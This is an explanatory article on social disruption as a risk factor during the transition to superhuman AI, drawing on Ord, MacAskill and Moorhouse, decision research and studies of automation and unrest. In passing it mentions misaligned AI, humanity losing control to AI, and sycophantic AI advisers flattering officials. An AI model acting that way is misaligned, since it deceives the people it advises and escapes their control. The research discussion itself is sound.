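# Social disruption as a source of risk in the transition to superhuman AI, and proposals for improving collective human intelligence

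## What it means to call social disruption a risk factor

Social disruption is rapid upheaval in work, politics, institutions or shared knowledge that people and governments struggle to adapt to. Industrialisation and war have both caused it. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it again, and faster. Besides the hardship this would bring, they worry that governments, companies and the public may have to make their most dangerous decisions about AI in the same years, and that a society in turmoil may make those decisions badly. One proposed remedy is to improve collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to combine what its members know and solve problems together.

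The decisions in question concern superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This is a higher bar than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use for systems that outdo at least 90 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The transition is the period in which AI goes from rivalling human experts to far exceeding them. It could last decades, or it could happen quickly through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI of this kind could produce a century's worth of technical progress in a decade, which would leave people with many hard-to-reverse decisions and little time for each.

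### Hazards and risk factors

A hazard is something that could cause a catastrophe directly, such as a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, or a pathogen engineered to spread and kill. A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

The term "risk factor" comes from medicine. A death certificate usually gives one underlying cause, such as lung cancer, but other factors, such as smoking, make that disease more likely (Our World in Data, *How do researchers estimate the death toll caused by each risk factor*, 2023). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had worked on global health, applied the idea to existential risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. *Current and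 Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates Ord's definition of a risk factor to cover anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduces people's ability to respond to one.

The usual example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war would probably leave survivors and a civilisation to rebuild, but it could push governments to develop or use weapons that would leave neither. Something can be both a hazard and a risk factor. Ord puts the chance that climate change will directly cause an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, and guesses that it adds another 0.1 to 1 percentage points of risk by straining governments and the relations between them. Social disruption is almost entirely a risk factor. Layoffs and riots do not themselves end civilisations, but people may handle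 pathogens, weapons and AI systems less safely while they are going on.

### How much a factor adds

Ord's measure asks how far the probability of catastrophe would move if the factor moved and nothing else did. Write X for an existential catastrophe within some period and f for the level of the factor. The level has a present or "status quo" value, f_sq, a lowest achievable value, f_min, and a highest, f_max. Two differences then matter:

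Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

Pr(X | f = f_max) − Pr(X | f = f_sq)

The upper line gives the risk that the factor contributes at its present level, which is the most that reducing it could achieve. The lower line gives the risk that would follow if the factor got as bad as it can. Ord explained the idea in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*) by imagining a button that rules out great-power war for a century. He put total existential risk over that century at one in six and guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of it, or one in sixty, which is far more than the risk from asteroids.

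A risk factor can add more to existential risk than a hazard that might kill everyone, even if it kills nobody itself. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose there are only three hazards, that they strike independently, and that the chance of an existential catastrophe from each depends on how disrupted society is.

| Invented figures | Disruption at its minimum | Disruption at its present level | Disruption at its maximum |
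|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogen | 2.5% | 3% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| At least one of them | 9.3% | 11.7% | 18.1% |

Abolishing nuclear weapons in this world would cut the total by 0.9 points, from 11.7 to 10.8 percent. Reducing disruption to its minimum would cut it by 2.4 points, even though the table doesn't list disruption as a cause of death. Letting disruption rise to its maximum would add 6.4 points. When a factor is fairly low today and could rise steeply, most of the concern is about that rise.

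The contributions do not add up to the total because they overlap. If engineered pathogens had already been eliminated in the invented world, calming society would lower the risk by only 2.0 points, since disruption would have one less hazard to aggravate. Ord accepts this, and values the measure because it puts hazards and factors on one scale, so people can compare the contribution of international tension with that of asteroids.

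The formula should be read as describing what happens when Ord's imaginary button changes the risk factor and leaves everything else the same. Comparing turbulent years with calm ones can give a different result, because other things may also differ between them. Rapid progress in AI would both disrupt society and put more powerful systems into the world, so the disrupted years might be more dangerous even if the disruption itself added no risk.

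Ord is sceptical of "double catastrophe" stories, in which two things go wrong together, because two independent events that each have a one in a hundred chance will coincide only one time in ten thousand. He said such a combination would matter only if the two were correlated, or if the risk factor acted on one of the largest risks. Social disruption meets both conditions in theory. The same technical progress would drive both the disruption and the risk from AI, which Ord rates the highest, at one in ten this century. He speculated that the strain from a middling amount of climate change might raise the risk from AI or engineered pandemics by a tenth. If disruption did the same to his figure for AI, it would add about one percentage point. But he offered the climate estimate as a sketch, and said that nobody had seriously challenged him on it.

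Such numbers are guesses, and informed people disagree about how much to trust them. Four participants in a red-team exercise wrote *A critique of The Precipice*, which praises the distinction between risks and risk factors but criticizes the probabilities. The critics argue that these rest on expert intuition, and they see no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. Their objection applies more strongly to a factor than to a hazard, because a factor's contribution is the difference between two guesses, one of them about a world that nobody will ever observe.

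Ord himself called the concept of a risk factor dangerous. Once people accept that indirect effects count, they can present almost any good cause as a "security factor", his term for the opposite of a risk factor, and effort shifts away from neglected work on particular threats. His example was better education, which might lower existential risk but might also serve as an excuse. The concept can be misused in the same way with social disruption, since most social policy affects it somehow. Calling social disruption a risk factor is useful only if the claim specifies the hazard and the decision that disruption would make worse.

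### Structural risk

Ord's measure gives the size of a contribution to risk but does not explain how the contribution comes about. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a way to think about this. Most analysts at the time divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to cause harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes everyone's environment and incentives.

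Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as an example. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced European governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped start and widen a war that few of them wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, though, the railways did harm even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. In cases like this, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

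They list the displacement of workers among AI's structural effects, along with monopoly and the erosion of privacy. They also argue that social conditions affect the safety of AI, using the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The argument about social disruption needs both directions of influence, because it holds that AI unsettles society and that the unsettled society then puts pressure on the people who build and regulate AI.

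Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen combine this approach with Ord's. They describe how AI that already existed in 2022 could raise existential risk, without any need for AGI, by shifting power among states, companies and citizens and by degrading information. For instance, belief in an arms race between the United States and China could discourage safety precautions even if neither country was about to gain a decisive lead. They call their thesis a hypothesis and make a plausible case for these effects, but they deliberately set aside the ways AI could help people manage the same risks, so the net effect remains unknown.

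### Haste, delay and the two ways risk accumulates

How much disruption matters also depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* describes a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state and grows with the time spent there. The standard example is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. If the yearly chance is h, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A step risk comes from moving to a new state. Waiting does not add to it, though what people do while they wait may change it. Ord's figure for AI is for a step risk. He gives a 50 percent chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself this century and a 20 percent chance that it loses control of the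 future if it does, for a combined chance of 10 percent.

Choosing between haste and delay means trading state risk against step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sorts the dangers other than AI into natural state risks, man-made state risks and man-made step risks, and examines how each interacts with the date at which superhuman AI arrives. The argument for haste is that superhuman AI, if it went well, could end many state risks, and each year without it prolongs our exposure to them, while delay allows time for preparation that can make the transition safer.

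Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the other dangers carry a risk of 0.2 percent a year and that building superhuman AI today carries a step risk of 10 percent. Waiting ten years then adds about 2 percent in state risk. If researchers and governments use those years to reduce the step risk to 7 percent, the total risk is 8.8 percent, which is lower than if they had built it immediately. If turbulence during those years lets them reduce the step risk only to 9 percent, the total is 10.8 percent and waiting has increased the risk.

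So the value of delay depends on the condition of society during the delay. Moving faster isn't necessarily safer, because faster change is likely to cause more disruption, so the 10 percent for an immediate step may already be too low. Both people who want more time for safety research and people who want to press ahead therefore have a reason to care about social stability.

### The argument as a chain

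With these terms in place, the argument runs in four steps.

1. Fast technical change causes social disruption.
2. Social disruption weakens collective decisions.
3. Weakened decisions raise the chance of catastrophe.
4. Better collective intelligence could protect decisions from disruption, and could help people to catch a bad decision before it ends in catastrophe.

The first three are causal claims and the last is a proposal. The causal claims depend on one another. If societies absorb fast change without much trouble, or if governments make decisions about as well in turmoil as in calm, disruption adds little to existential risk, however painful it is. Disruption could even reduce the risk, since an alarmed public may force developers to slow down.

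The idea dates back to at least 2023, when the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* argued that AI would start to overwhelm existing institutions before it surpassed human ability, and that people would rely on those same institutions to manage whatever came next.

The most useful model of how weakened decisions raise the chance of catastrophe comes from outside the study of AI. *Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection: preventing a disaster, responding to one that has begun, and being resilient enough to survive it. Extinction is most likely where all three are weak, and the paper identifies underlying risk factors that weaken the layers without posing an immediate threat of extinction themselves. Weakening all three layers at once could greatly increase the risk. To use invented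 numbers, if each layer fails one time in ten, independently of the others, a threat gets past all three one time in a thousand. If disruption doubles every layer's failure rate, a threat gets past all three eight times in a thousand.

The proposal to strengthen collective intelligence applies the same logic in reverse, since one improvement could reduce many risks. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against both a gust of wind and a stumble. That generality is attractive when nobody knows which threat will come first, but it also makes the proposal resemble the diffuse good works that Ord warned about.

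There is little direct research on the whole chain. The Millennium Project, an international futures-research organisation, reports in *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* that it found little in-depth work on how AGI would affect social coherence beyond unemployment. The organisation has an interest in reporting this gap, since it is proposing a study to fill it, but it had looked fairly widely. In one earlier project, 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries assessed possible rules for governing AGI. Another produced three scenarios for work in 2050 and took them to 29 national workshops. The proposed study would identify ways social coherence could change and evaluate possible responses by governments and others.

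The technical literature on AI catastrophe does not fill this gap either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a long analysis of how civilisation could fail, sets out how the probabilities of a catastrophe and of its existential outcomes relate to each other, but states that it cannot rank the assumptions that dominate total risk. So nobody has measured the quantity that Ord's formula defines for social disruption. The existing evidence concerns individual causal links and comes mostly from older fields, such as the history of mechanisation and the study of how groups make judgements.

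## How technical change can outrun human decisions

AI will cause social disruption on the scale that worries these researchers only if technology changes faster than people can adjust to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the most detailed case that it will. MacAskill and Moorhouse use growth rates in research to estimate how fast technology might advance, then ask whether people could keep up.

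### The growth of research effort

They define research effort as the amount of thinking that goes into research, measured by how many human researchers could do the same work. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. For AI, they multiply two trends. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable "AI researchers" each year as the year before.

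MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the projected growth in AI research effort as more than 500 times faster than growth in human research effort, since an annual rise of 2,400 percent is 600 times a rise of 4 percent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, because AI research effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

While AI does little of the world's research, this growth barely affects the total. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units and AI contributes one. The total rises from 101 to 129 after one year and to 733 after two. The sudden rise comes when AI reaches parity, the point at which it can do about as much research as all human researchers together. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades and possible well within one. They relied partly on benchmark results, but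 acknowledged that benchmark problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real researchers have to choose a direction and may wait days for an experiment to finish.

The trends could also stop. The authors expect that the largest computations used to train new models can grow about 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as the supply of electricity. After that, progress would depend more on better software. An intelligence explosion could continue through software alone, but only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. Otherwise each improvement would be smaller than the last and progress would fade. They see a roughly even chance that software improvements can sustain themselves.

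They therefore give two scenarios for the decade after parity:

| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over the whole decade | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

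### A century of technology in a decade

More research effort does not produce a proportional increase in technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model from growth economics that allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. A standard form of such a model is:

g = c · R^λ / A^β

Here g is the rate of technical progress, R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ were 0.5, four times as many researchers would only double the rate of progress. When β is above 0, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out ("fishing out"), so research effort has to keep growing to hold the rate steady.

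With both effects included, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Their conservative scenario far exceeds this, producing more than three hundred years of progress at current rates in the model.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that thinking can substitute for everything else that research requires. Drug trials take time however clever their designers are, and laboratories need equipment. The authors allow for this by supposing that research effort would have to grow 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario, but they assume this figure without estimating it. They add that AI could reanalyse old data, run simulations and design more informative experiments. They also argue that the overall pace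 is an average, so rapid progress in mathematics or computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine.

The averaging supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast more than it supports the argument about social disruption. A century of progress in mathematics within a decade would not by itself put anyone out of work. Disruption depends on how quickly the technologies that people live, work and fight with change, and those technologies often require the slower kinds of research. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of overall progress in a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI and countries do not agree to slow down.

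### History at ten times the speed

To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believes that war has begun, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

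Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that being forced to decide within 24 hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

If human thought sped up along with everything else, though, the same events would just happen sooner. The difficulty arises because technology would speed up and people would not. So MacAskill and Moorhouse reverse the story, imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of the usual time. People would have less time to understand each development but would still need to respond to it.

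The second version is the better guide. A real crisis consists partly of human actions, and a slow government often faces an equally slow opponent. Faster technical progress would not necessarily have shortened the negotiations over Cuba to 31 hours. It would have done so if the weapons had required faster decisions, for instance if one side feared that waiting a day would leave it unable to strike back. Otherwise, it would mainly have caused more problems to arise at once, so that each got less attention.

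Institutions work to timetables that may not speed up when technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days in advance. In 2020 a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because of this rule. If technology moved ten times faster, 15 days of notice would cover as much technical change as five months do now, and a four-year term of office would cover as much as forty years. Governments also learn by trying a policy, seeing it fail and correcting it, which can take decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would struggle to make decisions at that speed, but they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

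### Epistemic disruption

People can respond quickly to a new problem only if they can work out what is happening. Epistemic disruption is damage or sudden change to a society's ability to work out what is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause it in several ways.

One risk is very strong persuasion. By one estimate, propagandists spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year and advertisers spend hundreds of billions online, so there is plenty of money for systems that argue well for whatever the customer wants. Another risk is that people start resisting all persuasion. Someone who knows that a machine can argue convincingly for anything has a reason to discount good arguments too, much as people who know about deepfakes may doubt genuine photographs. Public warnings about manipulation could therefore make people harder to inform as well as harder to fool.

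They also worry about viral ideologies, sets of ideas that spread widely despite being false or harmful. The belief that Jews murdered Christians for their blood lasted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Practical consequences used to limit how badly wrong people could be. That check may weaken as survival depends less on accurate beliefs, while AI makes it easier to find ideas that spread well.

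Finally, people may fail to act on important new truths. Research by AI could turn up findings as unsettling as the theory of evolution once was. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about the shock than that governments and the public might ignore the findings out of inertia, vested interest or distrust of AI.

Even so, they think AI will probably improve reasoning overall. AI could check claims quickly, forecast better than people and explain complicated questions for as long as a user wants. One experiment has already found that short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also expect competition to favour honest models because users will prefer them.

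That last expectation is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which warns that AI advisers could be sycophantic, telling users what they already believe, and observes that politicians choose human advisers partly for loyalty and ideological agreement. People who choose advisers this way may prefer an AI that flatters them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI may become able to disrupt public reasoning before it can help anyone manage the disruption. Its effect could therefore be good over the whole transition but bad in the early years, when people would be making some of the most important decisions.

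### Decisions under threat and time pressure

Research supports only parts of the seemingly obvious claim that people decide badly when hurried or threatened. In the best-known theory, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that a threat makes individuals, groups and organisations take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands. Both changes push people back towards the response they know best. This can be sensible when conditions are changing gradually, because what worked before will probably work again. But it can make the danger worse under radical change, such as a century of technological progress in a decade.

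Staw and colleagues also made a prediction that is often forgotten: when a group blames its own failings for the threat, or doesn't expect to win, it becomes less united and its leaders lose control. A government facing rapid AI progress could plausibly become either more or less united. Staw and colleagues based the theory on a review of existing studies, and much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that later researchers had often applied the theory without keeping to its assumptions, and that it remains unclear which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

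One direct test contradicted the theory's prediction that senior people listen less under stress, finding instead that both senior and junior people listened more. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991), 78 students at a US Navy technical school judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Each man then saw the choice of a senior or junior partner, who was in fact an actor or stand-in on videotape, and could change his own answer. The researchers told some of the men that tear gas would enter the room and that only their own final answers would count for the team. When their partners disagreed, men senior to their partners kept their own answers 60 percent of the time under stress and 73 percent of the time without it. Men junior to their partners did so 41 percent of the time under stress and 57 percent without it.

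The patterns had no discernible right answer, so the experiment could not show whether deferring improved anyone's judgement. Listening more does not always help. Driskell and Salas also describe a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during landing, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take over. In a different simulation, of a conflict between groups, large increases in perceived threat went with worse problem solving.

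Studies of national leaders are closer to the decisions at issue. They often measure integrative complexity, a score for how far a text draws distinctions and considers more than one side of a question. *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored diplomatic messages from five crises. Messages were simpler in the two that ended in war (1914 and 1950) than in the three that ended peacefully (1911, 1948 and 1962). Complexity fell toward the climax of the 1914 crisis and rose toward the climax of the 1962 crisis. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) found that Kennedy's officials maintained moderate complexity even at the most dangerous moments of the Cuban missile crisis.

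These results don't establish that simple thinking causes war, since leaders who have already chosen to fight may have less reason to express themselves subtly. They do show that extreme danger doesn't always simplify thinking. *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) found that leaders of the great powers showed less complex thinking in crises that began with violence, but more complex thinking when the threat was to a country's existence or could cause grave damage. If that pattern holds for AI, leaders might think carefully about a danger they recognised as grave, but less carefully after a riot or an attack.

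Laboratory studies suggest that time pressure harms decisions more reliably than stress does. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, people with a deadline looked at less information and were influenced more by the wording of a choice. They avoided risk more when the options were described as gains and sought it more when they were described as losses. The results for stress conflict. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people and found no effect on risky choices about money. A meta-analysis, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found no significant effect on people's preference for smaller, earlier rewards. But in *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that stressed men chose options with long-term rewards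 less often. All of these experiments used short individual tasks, so they are weak evidence of how a cabinet or a company board would decide over several months.

Decisions can be fast without being careless. For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) interviewed executives at eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing rapidly. Four firms made major decisions within four months, while the others took six to eighteen. The fast firms considered more alternatives and used more information, especially up-to-date figures on their own operations and competitors, and they performed better. Eight firms are too few to settle the question, and a company can choose a product without the consent of voters or foreign governments. But the study suggests that the quality of a quick decision depends heavily on the information and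 advice already in place.

### Faster advice and slower adoption

AI that can do a century of research in a decade could also help people make decisions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. Suppose that gathering and analysing information takes 60 percent of the time needed for a decision, and AI reduces that part to nothing. The whole decision becomes 2.5 times faster, well short of the tenfold speedup in research. Going further would mean letting AI make the decision, which raises the problem of keeping it under human control.

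Help from AI may also come late. Some decisions will arise before AI is good enough to advise on them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that civil servants in sensitive areas of the US and British governments could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Officials who do not understand a subject may be unable to judge between conflicting advice.

Technology may not speed up so much. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse saw signs that developers were gaining less than before from enlarging the first stage of training. More of the improvement was coming from training models to reason, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected those gains to slow eventually too, in line with growth in computing power. But the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

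AI could also do a growing share of the research without speeding it up. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI might do little more than supply the increase. That would be consistent with the model MacAskill and Moorhouse use, but the acceleration they predict requires research effort to grow much faster than the problems get harder.

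Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, since users and regulators will want evidence that a system is safe.

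Both sides agree that institutions change slowly, but they disagree about the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow institutions slow the technology too, which gives people time to adapt, while MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the technology advances without waiting for institutions. Which happens probably depends on whose permission is needed. A hospital can refuse to use an AI system until a regulator approves it, so medicine may change at a pace that doctors and patients can manage. But a government can't control when a rival deploys a new weapon, and a company can't control when a competitor releases a more powerful model.

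## How displacement by machines has led to unrest

Machines have taken over people's work for more than two centuries, and most of the workers who lost out did not riot. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies a famous case in which workers did riot, but describes social unrest caused by technological unemployment as rare. Anyone who expects AI to cause unrest therefore has to explain why displacement (losing work or income because machines take over tasks) sometimes leads to political action but usually doesn't.

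Displaced workers lose income and often status too, since a job gives people a place among their neighbours and a reason to feel useful. People who suffer these losses alone may treat them as private misfortunes. When half a village loses its winter wages in the same year, the loss is much harder to see as a personal failing, and the people affected already know one another. To protest, they still need someone to hold responsible, such as an employer, a government or a foreign competitor, and some way to act together, such as a union, a party or a crowd. They may instead leave for another job. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses "voice" and "exit".

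Voice can mean a vote, a peaceful demonstration, a strike or arson, and these have very different consequences. The best evidence that machines caused riots comes from one episode in England. The evidence from recent decades mostly concerns voting.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In early nineteenth-century England, farm labourers spent the winter threshing, or separating grain from its husks, by hand. The work could supply up to half their income in those months. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830, labourers and local craftsmen in Kent began to riot in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing". The unrest spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second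 half of 1830 alone. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

The unrest had other sources besides the machines, including a bad harvest, strain on poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

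That comparison could understate the effect of machines, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it, because some other feature of a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Clay should have affected riots only through the number of machines, and parishes with more clay did not differ noticeably in population density, poor relief or earlier unrest. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and about half as many riots.

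The soil-based method gives an estimate of 6.4 to 6.6 more riots for each extra machine, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger figure is probably too high, because most machines were not recorded. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had a published advertisement for one. If there were several unrecorded machines for each recorded one, the method attributes the riots they all caused to the recorded machine alone. If one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, the true effect would be roughly 0.7 riots per machine. The soil evidence gives good reason to think that the machines caused riots, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

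Displaced labourers also seem to have been less likely to riot where they could find other work or had another source of income. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre as in the more distant half, presumably because people could leave for the towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, since they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

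Threshing machines were also unusually easy to blame. Each stood on a particular farm, and its owner was often the man who had stopped paying the wages. The machines created little new work for the men they replaced, since horses, women and boys operated them. After the riots began in the village of Elham, they spread by example, and parishes closer to Elham had more of them. The amount of unrest therefore depends on more than how many people lose work.

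### Robots, imports and votes

Unlike most English farm labourers in 1830, workers in today's rich democracies can vote, and researchers have found the clearest political effects of displacement in elections.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because someone already displaced by a robot may now work in a shop. The researchers therefore estimated exposure from the jobs that similar people in the same region had held before the robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. In a 2019 working paper, they also used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption at home, which helps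 rule out purely local causes.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked. The gap is large given that average support for these parties in the sample was about 5 percent. It remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy and, according to the working paper, felt less able to influence politics. Some may therefore have withdrawn from politics instead of protesting.

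Left-wing parties usually offer more generous benefits, so it isn't obvious why losing work to a robot should push people to the right. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggested that the decline of trade unions was part of the reason. A union gives workers a way to organise around their jobs and directs their anger at employers. Without one, a party that blames foreigners or the elite may reach them first. Stanig's team was still collecting data to test this.

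Import competition can have similar effects to automation because it destroys particular kinds of job in particular places. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured how exposed each local labour market in the United States was to Chinese imports, based on which industries employed people there. They isolated the import growth that came from changes in China and compared districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

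| Change from 2002 to 2010 | More exposed district compared with less exposed district |
|---|---|
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | 11.8 percentage points higher |
| Republican share of the vote | No clear difference |
| Turnout among registered voters | 2.6 percentage points higher |
| Donations from left-wing donors | About 35 percent higher |
| Donations from right-wing donors | About 23 percent higher |
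| Donations from moderate donors | No clear difference |

Republicans could win more seats without clearly winning more votes because they appear to have gained in closely fought districts and lost ground in districts that were already safe for one party or the other. But these estimates are imprecise, and the result for seats is only just statistically significant. Autor and colleagues describe their evidence overall as "strong though not definitive".

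Their results also show how the same loss can lead people to blame different groups. Exposed majority-white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. The study cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. One is that job losses reduce local tax revenue and increase demand for public support, so groups compete harder for government money. The other is that hardship strengthens people's attachment to their own ethnic or social group, which politicians can exploit.

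Almost all of the surge in imports had happened by 2008, but the resulting Republican gains in Congress first appeared in the 2010 elections and were still visible in 2016. During a rapid transition, a government could still be dealing with the political effects of one wave of displacement when the next began.

### Why financial crises differ from recessions

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) found in *Going to Extremes* that not every deep recession produces political upheaval, which implies that hardship alone is not enough to cause it. They assembled the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, together with yearly counts of general strikes, violent riots and anti-government demonstrations since 1919. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, equivalent to a rise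 from 10 percent of the vote to 13 percent. The far left did not gain to the same extent.

Strikes, riots and demonstrations also became much more frequent after these financial crises. Government majorities shrank and parliaments divided into more parties, especially after the Second World War. Ordinary recessions had little or no political effect, and severe slumps without a financial crisis had much smaller effects.

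The far-right result covers a shorter period than the one in the paper's title, because Funke and colleagues could not reliably classify extremist parties before 1919. Their main measure also adds together strikes, riots and demonstrations, although a peaceful march and a riot may affect a government quite differently.

Banking crises may stand out because the public can blame bankers and the governments that rescue them, whereas an ordinary recession can seem to be no one's fault. Job losses from AI might resemble a banking crisis in this way, since the public could easily name the companies and executives who had profited. If an AI investment boom ended in bank failures, it could produce both kinds of grievance at once.

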